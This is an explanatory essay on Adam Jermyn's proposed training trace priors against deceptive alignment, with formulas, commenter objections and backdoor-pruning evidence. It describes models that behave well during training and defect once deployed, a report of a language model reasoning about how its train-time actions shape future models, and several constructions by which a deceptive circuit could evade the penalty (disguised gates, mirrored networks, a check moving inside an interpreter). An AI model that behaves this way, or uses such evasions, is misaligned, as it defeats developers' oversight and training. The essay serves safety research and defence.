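# Training trace priors: Adam Jermyn's proposal against deceptive alignment

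## What is a training trace prior, and how does it penalise untested parts of a model?

A training trace prior is a rule that favours machine-learning models in which the training data exercised more of the internal machinery. Adam Jermyn proposed it in *Training Trace Priors*, a short post on the forum LessWrong dated 13 June 2022. He wanted to reduce the chance that training produces a model that behaves well while its developers are training it but pursues its own goals once deployed. Jermyn, an astrophysicist who moved into independent AI safety research in 2022 according to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*, called the post "very much working notes" and claimed that the idea offered "at least a few bits of optimization away from deception". Three more posts followed that month, on considering several parts of a model at once (15 June), how the approach compares with priors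 that favour fast computation (26 June), and altering a model's internal activations during training (29 June).

### Deceptive alignment and the choice between models

The feared outcome is called deceptive alignment. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave a small example of why it could benefit a model. A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but it has acquired the objective of reaching corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and the first two are training. If the robot visits B during training, the training process rewrites its objective to A. After training, its objective no longer changes. A robot that heads straight for B therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A in both training runs keeps its objective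 and reaches B in the remaining three. If the robot knows all this, it can better achieve its objective by going to A until training ends.

Hubinger and colleagues call it defection when such a model stops serving the developers' objective and starts serving its own. They argue that this requires the model to have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, to have some idea of what training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification to end eventually. They treat whether this is possible and whether it is likely as separate questions. Some of this reasoning has since appeared in a working system. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will shape future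 models, though the goals it seemed to protect were ones it believed its developers shared.

A deceptively aligned model and an aligned one behave the same way during training, as Hubinger pointed out in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Observing a model in training therefore can't show whether it is deceptive, and something other than behaviour on the training data must determine which of the two training produces. Hubinger gives the example of an image classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. Colour and shape separate the two classes equally well, and the network is found to have relied on colour only when someone swaps the colours.

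Leanings of this sort can be described as a prior, a weighting over all possible models that sets how strongly each is favoured before any training data are considered. The data then rule out models that fit badly, but they don't change the relative odds of models that fit equally well. If deceptive and aligned models both fit the data, changing the prior can still change the odds between them, and this is what Jermyn proposes to do.

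Jermyn uses boolean circuits as a simple stand-in for trained models. A boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes zeros and ones as input and outputs a single 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. An execution trace is the list of every gate's output when the circuit runs on one input. The traces from N training inputs form a table with a row for each input and a column for each gate. The share of ones in a column is the fraction of training inputs on which that gate was active. The one-gate trace prior, the version Jermyn develops first, uses only these shares and ignores how the columns relate to one another.

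### From idle parts to suspect parts

The argument starts from the claim that a deceptive model must contain a deployment check, which detects whether training has ended, and some machinery that acts on the result. The check has to come out negative throughout training. If it came out positive, the model would defect, its score would drop, and training would select better models instead. So a deceptive model that survives training contains a component whose output never changed on the training data. In *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors*, the post of 26 June, Jermyn describes the simplest case as a gate that always outputs False in training and True in deployment.

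Any part of a model that training never exercised is untested, so there is no reason to trust it, and it is the natural place for a hidden goal if the model has one. A prior can therefore penalise a circuit for containing such parts, even if nobody knows what they do. Jermyn compares the approach to fuzzing, a way of testing software in which an automated tool generates inputs to trigger as many of a program's behaviours as possible.

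A minimal circuit shows which gates the penalty would catch. Let *a* be the action the developers want, *b* the action that serves the model's own goal, and *d* the output of the deployment check. The circuit computes

(*a* AND NOT *d*) OR (*b* AND *d*).

In training, *d* is always 0, so three gates are constant: the one that outputs *d*, the NOT gate, and the gate that computes *b* AND *d*. The other two gates pass *a* along, so they vary with *a*. The gates that compute *b* may also vary, since a model could plan its defection on every run and then discard the result. Jermyn's first post treats the defecting machinery as never active, but the argument only needs the switch to be constant. If we remove the three constant gates and connect *a* directly to the output, the circuit behaves exactly as before on every training input but can no longer defect by this route.

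A gate is "idle" here if its output stays the same from run to run, whether that output is 0 or 1. It still computes something on every run, as every gate in a circuit does.

The argument leans on several assumptions, some of them safer than others:

- Defection during training shows up in the loss, the score that training tries to bring down. If a lapse were too slight or too rare to register, the check could fire now and then, and its gate would no longer be constant.
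- Defecting takes a component of its own, one that ordinary work leaves idle. When a commenter questioned this, Jermyn answered: "Without hidden behaviors (suitably defined), you can't have deception." A lot hangs on the words in the parentheses, and Jermyn agreed that the right definition was still to be found.
- The deployment check sits in the same place in the circuit on every run. The post itself raises the possibility that it moves around, and calls it a very big problem.
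- Well-behaved models can manage without constant gates. If they carry as many as deceptive models do, the penalty falls on both alike. A routine for handling an emergency that never came up in the training data is, as far as its trace goes, indistinguishable from a deployment check.
- Training picks models roughly in the way a prior would. Hubinger's talk cites experiments in support of this. They compared how likely gradient descent, the usual training method, is to arrive at a particular model with how likely one is to hit on it by drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that perform well. The two probabilities came out fairly similar. But Hubinger also cites cases where repeated runs of the same training ended in very different models, and leaned only a little towards the view that the route does not matter.

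### The entropy version

Jermyn's first formula gives each circuit a weight

p ∝ exp( −Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(j) ln pᵢ(j) ).

Here i runs over the gates, j over the outputs 0 and 1, and pᵢ(j) is the share of training runs in which gate i outputs j. The term −Σⱼ pᵢ(j) ln pᵢ(j) is the entropy of gate i, which measures how unpredictable its output is. It is 0 for a gate that never changes and ln 2, about 0.69, for one that outputs 0 and 1 equally often. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, each gate multiplies the circuit's weight by its own factor, which is 2 for a balanced gate and 1 for a constant one. A gate that is active in 1% of runs has an entropy of 0.056 and a factor of about 1.06, so the formula barely separates it from a gate that never fires. Jermyn leaves constant input wires out of the sum, since a useful circuit may need a fixed 0 or 1.

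Each gate multiplies a circuit's weight by at least 1, so a constant gate is penalised only relative to a balanced one. A balanced gate doubles the weight even if it does nothing, so adding ten balanced gates that lead nowhere multiplies the weight by 1,024. Because circuits can be padded this way without limit, the weights of all circuits add up to infinity and can't be turned into probabilities. The trace prior therefore has to be combined with a complexity prior, which favours circuits with fewer gates or shorter descriptions. This works if the total weight the complexity prior gives to circuits of a given size shrinks by clearly more than half with each added gate.

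Jermyn does not commit to any particular complexity prior. He treats the trace prior as a regulariser, an extra penalty added to another weighting that already sums to a finite total. The choice of complexity prior still matters for safety. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* remarks that simple programs are likely to be deceptive, and if that is right, the complexity prior may favour the models that the trace prior is meant to penalise.

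Another difficulty, which Jermyn raises in the first post, is that the prior can penalise sensible modular designs. Suppose a circuit has to tell cats from dogs, and only 1% of the training pictures show dogs. A sensible engineer might build a separate sub-circuit for recognising dogs. If it has 100 gates that become active only when a dog appears, each contributes a factor of 1.06, compared with 2 for a balanced gate. Over 100 gates the shortfall is about 92 bits, where each bit halves the weight. The deceptive switch in the small circuit above has three constant gates, so its shortfall is only 3 bits. The entropy version therefore penalises the dog recogniser about thirty times as much as the switch, measured in bits.

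The prior could make models harder to inspect as well as hurt their performance. Jermyn warns that it could push models towards obfuscation, because a model under strong pressure to do well in training might mix its computations together just to keep every gate busy. He later told a commenter that the entropy version was only a simple starting point and that he did not endorse it.

### The revised version and its threshold

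The replacement is meant to leave ordinary unevenness alone and to charge only for gates that hardly ever change:

p ∝ exp( −Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(j)ᵐ ),

where m is a positive number, usually a large one. Raising a share to a high power drives it towards zero unless it was very close to 1 to begin with. A balanced gate with m = 20 contributes 2 × 0.5²⁰, or about two millionths. A constant gate contributes 1ᵐ + 0ᵐ = 1 whatever the value of m. So each constant gate costs the circuit 1 nat, which means that it divides the weight by e, about 2.72. In bits that is 1.44.

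The small deceptive circuit has three constant gates, so the prior penalises it by 3 nats, or 4.3 bits, which reduces its weight to about a twentieth of what it would otherwise be. If the other priors had made that circuit a thousand times likelier than an aligned alternative without constant gates, it would now be about fifty times likelier. Jermyn's claim of a few bits implies an effect of roughly this size.

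Jermyn wants every gate to produce each of its outputs at least q times in N training runs. The penalty should be flat for gates that are active in a share of runs between q/N and 1 − q/N, and should take effect outside that range. He calls q "a sort of safety parameter"; a larger q requires more evidence that a gate has been tested. For a fixed q, more training runs widen the flat range, because rarer behaviour has more chances to occur q times.

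The post then sets m ∼ log N/q, which is far too low. A gate that is active in exactly q of the N runs receives a penalty of approximately (1 − q/N)ᵐ, which is close to exp(−mq/N). For that to be small, m has to be several times N/q. If N = 10,000 and q = 20, for example, N/q is 500 and its natural logarithm is 6.2. A gate that has met the threshold then still receives 0.99 of the full penalty with m = 6.2, compared with 0.05 with m = 1,500. Reading the expression as (log N)/q gives a worse result, because m drops below 1 and balanced gates are penalised more than constant ones.

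The table gives the penalties for gates with different levels of activity. It includes m = 20, the value Jermyn used to plot the curve.

| Share of runs in which the gate is active | Entropy version: factor on the weight | Revised version, m = 6.2: charge in nats | Revised version, m = 20: charge in nats | Revised version, m = 1,500: charge in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
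| 10% | 1.38 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 0.2% (20 runs in 10,000) | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 0.01% (1 run in 10,000) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The idea still works with this correction. Setting m to (N/q) × ln(1/ε) keeps the penalty at the threshold no higher than a chosen small number ε. For ε = 0.05, this gives the 1,500 in the last column. The cut-off is still gradual, so a gate that fired once in 10,000 runs gets slightly less than the full penalty.

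With m at that level, the modularity objection no longer applies, at least to parts that training exercises. If 1% of 10,000 pictures are dogs, the dog recogniser's gates are active 100 times, well above the threshold of 20. The total penalty for its 100 gates is less than a ten-thousandth of a nat, compared with 82 nats at m = 20. A complexity prior is still needed, because balanced gates no longer increase a circuit's weight but barely reduce it either. There are therefore still infinitely many padded circuits, and their weights still add up to infinity.

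The revised version does require a long record. The straightforward way to compute the penalty, according to the post, is to run each circuit N extra times for every training evaluation and take the traces from those runs. The extra computation is proportional to N, so N = 10,000 means 10,000 extra runs per training evaluation. A smaller N reduces the computation, but with N = 100 and q still at 20, the prior penalises any gate that is active in less than a fifth of the runs, which again includes those in the dog recogniser.

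## Can a deceptive model avoid the penalty?

The trace prior only works if a deceptive model has to leave some gates idle during training. A commenter on *Training Trace Priors* doubted this and gave an example from arithmetic. Suppose a model learns to add from problems such as 1 + 3, 2 + 5 and 3 + 7, where both numbers have one digit and the smaller comes first. After training, it correctly answers 10 + 2. The model has never seen an input like this, but it may have used the same algorithm as before, without running any part of itself for the first time. The commenter suggested that deception could work the same way, with the machinery that produced good behaviour on training inputs producing bad behaviour on others.

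### Deception without idle gates

Whether the addition example holds for individual gates depends on how the circuit adds, sometimes down to very small details. For example, a circuit that adds four-bit binary numbers must compute, at every position, whether exactly one of two bits, *x* and *y*, is 1. It can use either (*x* OR *y*) AND NOT (*x* AND *y*) or (*x* AND NOT *y*) OR (*y* AND NOT *x*), which always give the same answer.

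If training covers every pair of one-digit numbers with the smaller first, then at the position worth 8, the gate for *x* AND NOT *y* never outputs 1, because the second number is 8 or more whenever the first is. A circuit that uses the OR of two ANDs therefore has a gate that stays constant in training, and 10 + 2 switches it on for the first time. A circuit that uses the other formula has no constant gates and computes 12 with parts that training has exercised.

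Trained networks don't always learn one algorithm that carries over to new inputs. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer, a small network of the type used in language models, that had learned to add numbers. It processed each digit in a parallel stream and used different algorithms for different digit positions. If the tens column had been empty throughout training, a model like this might not have learned an algorithm that worked there. But the commenter's argument only requires that shared machinery be possible.

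It is possible for deception too, as a small change to the deceptive circuit from the previous section shows. That circuit outputs *a*, the action the developers want, unless the deployment check *d* is 1, in which case it outputs *b*. Suppose that *d* is *u* AND *v*, where *u* could mean that the model has internet access and *v* that nobody is checking its work. Each condition comes up in training, but the two never come up together. The whole circuit then has five gates, of which three are constant. Here is another circuit that gives the same output on every input:

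(*u* AND *w*) OR (*a* AND NOT *u*), where *w* = (*v* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND NOT *v*).

This circuit has eight gates, and the three extra gates remove the entire trace penalty. It outputs *b* if *u* and *v* are both 1, and *a* otherwise. No single gate computes whether training has ended, and none is constant in training as long as *a* and *b* vary. For example, the gate for *v* AND *b* is sometimes active on runs where *v* is 1 and *u* is 0, and the circuit then discards the result.

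Jermyn's reply to the addition example was that deception requires hidden behaviours, "suitably defined". That reply still holds for the eight-gate circuit, whose response to *u* and *v* together is a hidden behaviour because training never tested it. So having a hidden behaviour can't be defined as containing a constant gate.

A constant gate can also be part of a useful safeguard. If *d* means "smoke detected" and *b* means "shut down", the five-gate circuit is a fire safeguard, and the prior penalises it by the same 3 nats. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* describes a similar case, a physics simulator in which pairs of particles interact under some condition, perhaps when they are close together. The prior favours a circuit that computes only the interactions that occurred in training. If a different pair comes close after deployment, that circuit misses the interaction.

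Developers can protect a safeguard they know about by staging enough fires during training, but they can't stage a deployment convincing enough to trigger a plan to defect. If they could, they would see the model defect and would hardly need the prior.

### A check that moves around the circuit

Jermyn's main objection to his own proposal is that the deployment check might not stay in one place. The one-gate prior compares a gate's output across runs, which is only informative if the gate does the same job each time. Suppose the input determines which of 50 places in the circuit evaluates the check. On average, each place does this in one run out of 50. Its gates do other work in the remaining 49, so their outputs vary. The check comes out negative on every run, but no column in the table of traces is constant. Jermyn thought moving the check around like this would add only a few bits of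 complexity to a model.

A commenter on *Training Trace Priors* proposed a more explicit construction, starting from existing systems whose activity reveals little about what they are doing. One was Day & Night, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The rule treats "on" and "off" symmetrically, yet the grid can carry out any computation. Another was a style of hacking in which the attacker assembles a malicious program from pieces of code already installed on the computer, such as the Firefox browser's. Running the attack then looks very similar to running Firefox.

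The construction is a mirrored network with two halves, in which each neuron in one half always does the opposite of its counterpart in the other. The input layer randomly selects which half computes the answer, and the output layer discards the result from the other half. A neuron that would normally be active in 1% of runs is now active in 1% of the runs in which its half is selected and 99% of the rest, which averages to 50%. A deployment check that would always have output 0 now outputs 0 half the time and 1 half the time.

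Jermyn agreed that this works and called it a special case of the moving check. He didn't find it very worrying, though, because it doubles the size of the circuit, which a complexity prior can easily penalise.

This answer is convincing if the complexity prior counts gates. But if the prior measures the length of the shortest description, doubling adds little complexity, since "add a second copy with every output reversed" is a short instruction however large the network is. In a comment on Paul Bricman's *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice* (2022), Garrett Baker made the general point that a circuit-complexity prior differs from the Kolmogorov simplicity prior, which favours whatever a short program can produce. A model also doesn't need to mirror the whole network when only a few gates are idle. The commenter expected more efficient versions to exist, and the eight-gate circuit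 is one, at least for a check that combines two familiar conditions.

Jermyn worried more about a disguise that nobody has to construct. He imagined a model that has learned to act as an interpreter, a program that reads another program line by line and carries it out. Signals in a circuit only travel forwards, so this interpreter would consist of many similar units in a row, each carrying out one line.

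Suppose the program starts with a three-line loop that repeats more times on some inputs than on others, and the next line is the deployment check. If the loop repeats ten times, it takes up the first 30 units, and unit 31 performs the check. If it repeats eleven times, unit 31 performs a line of the loop instead, and unit 34 performs the check. The gates in unit 31 therefore vary from run to run. Even the gates that register the outcome of a test vary, because the loop has its own test for when to stop.

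Jermyn gave this example after a commenter asked why training would ever scatter a deployment check around a model. He answered that an interpreter could be useful for its own sake, because it lets a model work with higher-level abstractions, and that the check would then move as a by-product of ordinary loops. This could happen without the model being deceptive or interfering with its own training.

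Hiding the check in an existing interpreter takes little more than one extra line in the program it runs. If the circuit stores that program in constant input wires, the extra line may also escape the penalty, since Jermyn leaves such wires out of the sum. He guessed that implicit disguises like this could reduce the added penalty to that of a few extra gates. This argument rests on plausibility, and its importance depends on whether trained models contain anything like such an interpreter.

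### Why the pressure is only a few bits

A deceptive model can leave its idle gates visible and incur the trace penalty, or disguise them and incur the complexity prior's penalty for the disguise. The smaller of these two penalties limits how strongly the trace prior can discourage deception.

Suppose that the complexity prior penalizes each gate by 2 bits. Of the two small circuits, the open version has three constant gates and loses 3 nats, or 4.3 bits, under the trace prior. The disguised version has three extra gates and loses 6 bits under the complexity prior. The open version has the smaller penalty, so the trace prior reduces the weight of deceptive circuits by at most 4.3 bits.

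Making the penalty stronger helps only up to a point, because a deceptive circuit can be disguised. If developers multiply the penalty by ten, the open circuit loses 43 bits, but the disguised one still loses only 6, so a deceptive circuit need not lose more than 6 bits. One that started out a thousand times as likely as an aligned circuit would still be about sixteen times as likely. The fire safeguard would incur the full tenfold penalty unless its designers disguised it too.

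Jermyn gave this kind of reasoning in *Training Trace Priors* for his modest claim that "you have to work just a little harder to hide what you're doing". Going from a few gates to a few bits assumes that each gate takes only a few bits to describe. In a circuit of 1,000 gates, it takes about 20 bits to specify where a gate's two inputs come from, so a prior based on such descriptions would penalize three more gates by around 60 bits. The penalty could then be much stronger. But if the model already contains an interpreter, the disguise needs few or no new gates, so the limit on the penalty is low however many bits each gate takes.

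### Looking at several gates at once

Jermyn's follow-up of 15 June looks for hidden behaviour in combinations of gates. Two gates have four joint states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each gate may vary a great deal while one of these states never occurs, as with *u* and *v*, which are never both 1 in training. A multigate prior extends this to sets of k gates, which have 2ᵏ joint states:

p ∝ exp( −Σₛ Σⱼ pₛ(j)ᵐ ).

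Here s runs over all sets of k gates, j runs over their joint states, and pₛ(j) is the share of training runs in which set s is in state j. Jermyn sets k = ⌊log₂ N⌋, the largest k for which the joint states don't outnumber the N training runs. He wanted to favour models that visit as much of their state space as possible during training. He argued that as N and k grow, deceptive machinery could stay hidden only by becoming heavily obfuscated.

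The formula doesn't do this when m is large. A state that never occurs adds 0ᵐ = 0, and the sum is only substantial if a single state accounts for nearly all the runs. For example, two balanced gates that always agree are in state 00 half the time and 11 the other half, and never in 01 or 10. Their penalty is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, the same negligible amount as for a single balanced gate, so the formula hardly distinguishes them from two independent gates.

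The two-gate prior can even fail to penalize a constant gate that the one-gate prior would penalize. If one gate is constant and the other is balanced, two joint states again each occur in half the runs, and the penalty is again close to zero. A set of k gates incurs the full penalty only if all of them are constant. The five-gate deceptive circuit has three constant gates, so it would incur 3 nats for k = 2, 1 nat for k = 3 and next to nothing for k = 4.

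Entropy would reflect the missing states. It is 1 bit for the two gates that always agree and 2 bits for two independent balanced gates. Another option is to count the states that never occurred. With either measure, looking at pairs exposes the mirrored network, as Jermyn told the commenter, because each neuron and its counterpart are never active together. He added that the interpreter would still avoid the penalty.

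If the prior counts unvisited states, Jermyn's choice of k leaves too few runs for the number of states. With N = 1,000,000 runs, k is 19, and 19 gates have 524,288 joint states. Even if all 19 gates are balanced and independent, about 15% of those states (some 78,000) will go unseen by chance alone. For other values of N, the share is between roughly 14% and 37%. A smaller k would help. With 16 such gates and a million runs, every state would probably be seen.

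A smaller k would also reduce the computation, though not enough. A circuit of 1,000 gates contains a manageable 499,500 pairs, but about 7 × 10³⁹ sets of 19. A computer that checked a billion billion sets per second would need around 200 trillion years. Jermyn concluded that k would have to be very small in practice, and that deception might go undetected in sets of gates slightly larger than the largest ones anyone can check.

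He also objected that the prior penalises redundancy. If two parts of a model do the same calculation, their outputs always match, so the states in which they differ never arise. Yet duplication can make a program easier to read and modify. Penalising it could favour models that are hard to interpret and harder for training to improve.

The same problem arises without duplicates. An AND gate never outputs 1 while one of its inputs is 0, so it has an impossible joint state with any gate that feeds it. Counting unvisited states therefore penalizes ordinary wiring in every useful circuit. The count also doesn't distinguish deception from harmless redundancy, because the output of the eight-gate deceptive circuit agrees with *a* on every training run, as would a spare copy of *a*.

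### Embedding priors and the comparison with fuzzing

Jermyn's next idea was to compress the state of the whole model instead of going through sets of gates. An embedding prior uses a learned map from each list of gate outputs to a point in a space with only a few dimensions. It then divides this space into cubes, records how the training runs are distributed among them, and applies the same formula, with cubes in place of joint states. A circuit of 1,000 gates has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰¹, whereas a three-dimensional space with ten divisions along each axis has only 1,000 cubes. An empty cube again adds nothing to the penalty. Counting the empty cubes would be closer to what Jermyn wanted.

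He suggested training the map to keep states close together either when their gate outputs are similar, or when they come from similar inputs or lead to similar outputs. Either way, the map can ignore duplicated machinery, so the prior no longer has to penalise redundancy.

Unfortunately, the map can ignore a deployment check for much the same reason. A gate that always outputs 0 in training contributes nothing to the differences between training states, so a map learned from those states need not represent the gate. When the check comes out positive, the point may land in a cube that already contains many points from training. Jermyn called this a blind spot, where the map may leave out part of the state space because no training state was in it.

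Jermyn hoped that tools from fuzzing, or automated software testing, would offer a way around such blind spots. Software testers measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run, and the one-gate prior is close to a coverage measure for circuits. The fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop uses genetic algorithms to find inputs that increase coverage, and it has found significant bugs in widely used programs such as PHP and OpenSSL. Jermyn supposed that people who work on fuzzing must have met the same problem, but he didn't know how they dealt with it.

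Fuzzing searches for inputs that activate a model's idle parts, whereas the trace prior takes the training inputs as given and disfavours models with such parts. If a fuzzer found an input that made *d* output 1, the developers could see what the model does next. That won't always be feasible. If the check requires one particular 64-bit code, random guessing would take around 10¹⁹ attempts.

Mutation testing, another technique from software engineering, comes closer to the missing definition of hidden behaviour. The tester makes a small change to a program and sees whether any test now fails. If none does, the tests weren't checking that part, even if they ran it. In the eight-gate circuit, we can replace the gate for *v* AND *b* with a constant 0 without affecting the output on any training input. Mutation testing would therefore flag this gate, even though it appears active in the traces.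 It would also flag fire safeguards and spare copies. The interpreter remains difficult because damage to a gate in unit 31 would disrupt the loop on some training runs, so the tests would appear to cover that gate. Only deleting the deployment check from the interpreter's program would leave every training output unchanged.

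## Could the penalty be used to train a neural network?

A trace prior sets the relative odds of finished circuits from their traces, regardless of how one could be changed into another. Developers can't choose a neural network this way because there are too many candidates to list. Instead, they start with random weights, run some training examples and compute the gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each weight to reduce the error. They adjust all the weights slightly and repeat this many thousands of times. If no series of small steps leads to a particular network, training won't produce it, however highly the prior ranks it.

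### Scoring a network and changing it

Jermyn's simpler implementation, which runs each circuit N extra times, gives each model a score. Developers could use the score to compare several trained networks and discard the ones with the most idle parts, but not to work out how to change a network's weights.

Jermyn suggested strengthening the pathways in a neural network that training uses. A common type of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Jermyn counts the neuron as active when the sum is positive. Training would strengthen all of a neuron's outgoing weights the first q times it is active and the first q times it is inactive. Only the most recent N samples would count, since activity early in training is poor evidence about the finished model.

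Jermyn left open how large each boost should be. The rule also boosts neurons that are never active. With q = 20, such a neuron gets 20 boosts for its inactive runs, and a neuron that is active on 1% of 10,000 samples gets only twice as many. The idle neuron's weights therefore grow too, so the rule can't remove anything unless something else shrinks the weights.

### The dog classifier

A commenter thought that this kind of regulariser would interfere with ordinary learning, and gave the example of a classifier trained only on photos of dogs. The correct output is always "dog", with probability 1. Without any cats, there is no rarely used module, and the example involves no deception.

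Jermyn was puzzled at first. He asked what such a classifier was doing, and said he would rather replace any part that always gives the same output with constant wires. Someone who samples circuits from the prior can do that. But a network with random weights might initially give one photo a 1% chance of showing a dog, the next 25.78% and a third 99.76%. Gradient descent has to get from there to the right answer through a series of steps, none of which replaces a large network with a wire.

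The commenter pointed out that this random network already violates the penalty. The entropy version is lowest when each neuron is active on exactly half the photos, and almost none of them will be. Learning the task requires making some neurons less active and others more active, while the penalty pushes all of them back towards 50%. If the penalty is strong enough, the network may learn nothing. It may instead drift into a scrambled arrangement that keeps every neuron's activity near 50% while the rest of the network learns the task. Any network would have to do this before it learned much, including one that later became deceptive, so the penalty would no longer favour honest models over deceptive ones or the reverse.

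Jermyn agreed that the incentive points this way, but he wasn't sure how strongly. He replied that the threshold version, which he preferred, doesn't force activity towards 50% when the inputs are lopsided. He also conceded that turning a prior over circuits into a regulariser for neural networks is "pretty nontrivial", and that something well behaved in one setting can be very bad in the other.

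The threshold removes much of the early conflict. If a neuron's summed input follows a bell curve across the photos, then with q = 20 and N = 10,000 the neuron passes as long as its average input is within about 2.9 standard deviations of zero, so even a very lopsided random neuron passes.

The worry about scrambling is harder to dismiss. If training finds an arrangement that keeps neurons busy whatever the network computes, a deployment check learned later would also escape the penalty. A later check would still show up as idle if the arrangement only covers what the network had already learned. An experiment could show which happens, but nobody appears to have run one.

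### A count has no useful gradient

The commenter also couldn't see how to train on a threshold. Suppose a neuron was active in 19 of the last 10,000 runs and needs 20. A tiny change to a weight will almost always leave the count at 19, so the gradient is zero. It doesn't show which way to change the weight, even in the rare case where a tiny change would raise the count to 20.

Jermyn had been thinking of ad hoc changes to the weights on top of gradient descent. The commenter suggested an evolutionary approach, and Jermyn agreed that it would be much cleaner. An evolutionary search makes many variants of a network, scores them, and makes new variants of the best ones. It can use any score, including a count. However, it takes a lot of computation, because each variant yields only one number, whereas a gradient gives a direction for every weight at once. Computing the trace penalty also takes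 N runs per variant, so 1,000 variants with N = 10,000 would require ten million runs per generation.

Another option, which neither of them discussed, is to replace the count with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 as a neuron's summed input increases. This gives a gradient, but training may then satisfy the penalty by making an idle neuron barely active on a few photos, without testing what the neuron does. Unlike a gate in a boolean circuit, which outputs either 0 or 1, a neuron can be active at 0.001 and have practically no effect. Jermyn had wondered whether a version for neural networks should require the whole distribution of a neuron's activations to be broad, which would at least rule out such a slight shift.

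### Would unused weights shrink anyway?

Another commenter asked whether weight decay might already serve the same purpose as the penalty. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. The gradient pushes weights that help with the task back up, while the rest shrink toward zero. If each step removes a ten-thousandth of a weight, an unused weight falls to 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps and to about 0.005% after 100,000.

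Jermyn liked the idea and described it as a kind of mirror image of strengthening used pathways. But he thought a model could easily evade it by making every weight take part in something. The commenter was more worried about a circuit that helps with the task but is also deceptive, since weight decay wouldn't remove it. The commenter still hoped training could be steered towards an honest alternative.

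When Jermyn suggested that the deployment check might move around the network, the commenter asked what would push training towards such a design. The commenter argued that the network would need many separate checks and a way to choose between them, and that weight decay would penalise all of it. Jermyn answered with the interpreter example.

The point about interpreters settles the commenter's question only for networks that have a reason to contain an interpreter. For a check that sits in one place and never fires, weight decay does roughly what Jermyn wanted from the trace prior, and it needs no extra runs. Weight decay is already a standard part of training language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, found that stronger weight decay in the first phase of training makes these models easier to adapt later. The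 strength of weight decay therefore does affect what a model is like, although the study did not measure hidden behaviour.

### What pruning and coverage experiments found

There seems to be no published test of any version of a trace prior. The closest evidence comes from backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone deliberately trains into a model. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, much as a deceptive model would until its deployment check came out positive. Unlike a deceptive model, though, a backdoored model is trained on examples with the trigger, so the backdoor machinery is idle only on clean inputs, those without the trigger. A trace prior computed on all of the training data would therefore have no idle machinery to penalise.

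The result most favourable to Jermyn's idea predates it by four years. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) implanted backdoors in three networks, which made them misclassify faces with a particular pair of sunglasses, spoken digits with a noise pattern, and traffic signs with a sticky note. They recorded how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer was on clean inputs, then removed neurons one by one, starting with the least active. They stopped once accuracy on clean inputs dropped by more than 4%. By then the backdoors' success rates had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

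In these networks, much of the hidden behaviour did depend on neurons that were inactive on clean inputs, but many other inactive neurons had no role in it. The first neurons pruned responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and the backdoors collapsed only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer. Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker who expects this defence can implant a backdoor that doesn't use separate neurons.

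They also tried further training on clean data, which eliminated the face backdoor but only reduced the traffic-sign one from 99% to 92%. They say it survived because gradient descent only updates the weights of neurons that at least one input activates, so the backdoor neurons stay as they were. That supports Jermyn's view that ordinary training leaves untested parts unchanged, at least where weight decay is too weak to matter.

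Idle neurons are common in ordinary networks too. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates above a chosen threshold. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers. A network of 1,000 neurons would have 164 uncovered neurons even at the highest of these rates. If they were all constant, the penalty under Jermyn's revised prior would be 164 nats, compared with 3 nats for the deceptive switch with three constant gates. Training with the penalty might reduce the number of idle neurons, but most of a penalty this large would come from harmless ones.

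Coverage hasn't been a good guide to faults either. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that sets of test inputs revealed, and rarely found a significant correlation. For language models, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested coverage measures on five transformers. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, which suggests that coverage mostly responds to an input being new. It was better at tracking the diversity of the inputs, which it did in 26 of 33 configurations. High coverage is therefore a poor reason to trust a model, though these studies looked at ordinary mistakes and don't rule out that idle parts could reveal a hidden plan.

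### Do hidden behaviours in language models use idle parts?

Pruning has had mixed results on newer models. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of removing the least informative attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Which method worked best depended on whether the trigger was a sentence structure or a writing style. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) retested Fine-Pruning on models that handle both images and text. In an image-captioning model, Fine-Pruning cut one backdoor's success rate from 99.41% to 0.59%, but another's only from 97.85% to 86.91%. In a second model, the first of these backdoors still worked 96.88% of the time after Fine-Pruning.

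Yang and colleagues also examined how implanting the backdoor had changed the weights. Most of the changes pointed in the same directions as those from ordinary training on the task, but a few did not. Removing those few eliminated the backdoor, but the backdoor also relied on the ordinary changes, since it was mostly ineffective without them.

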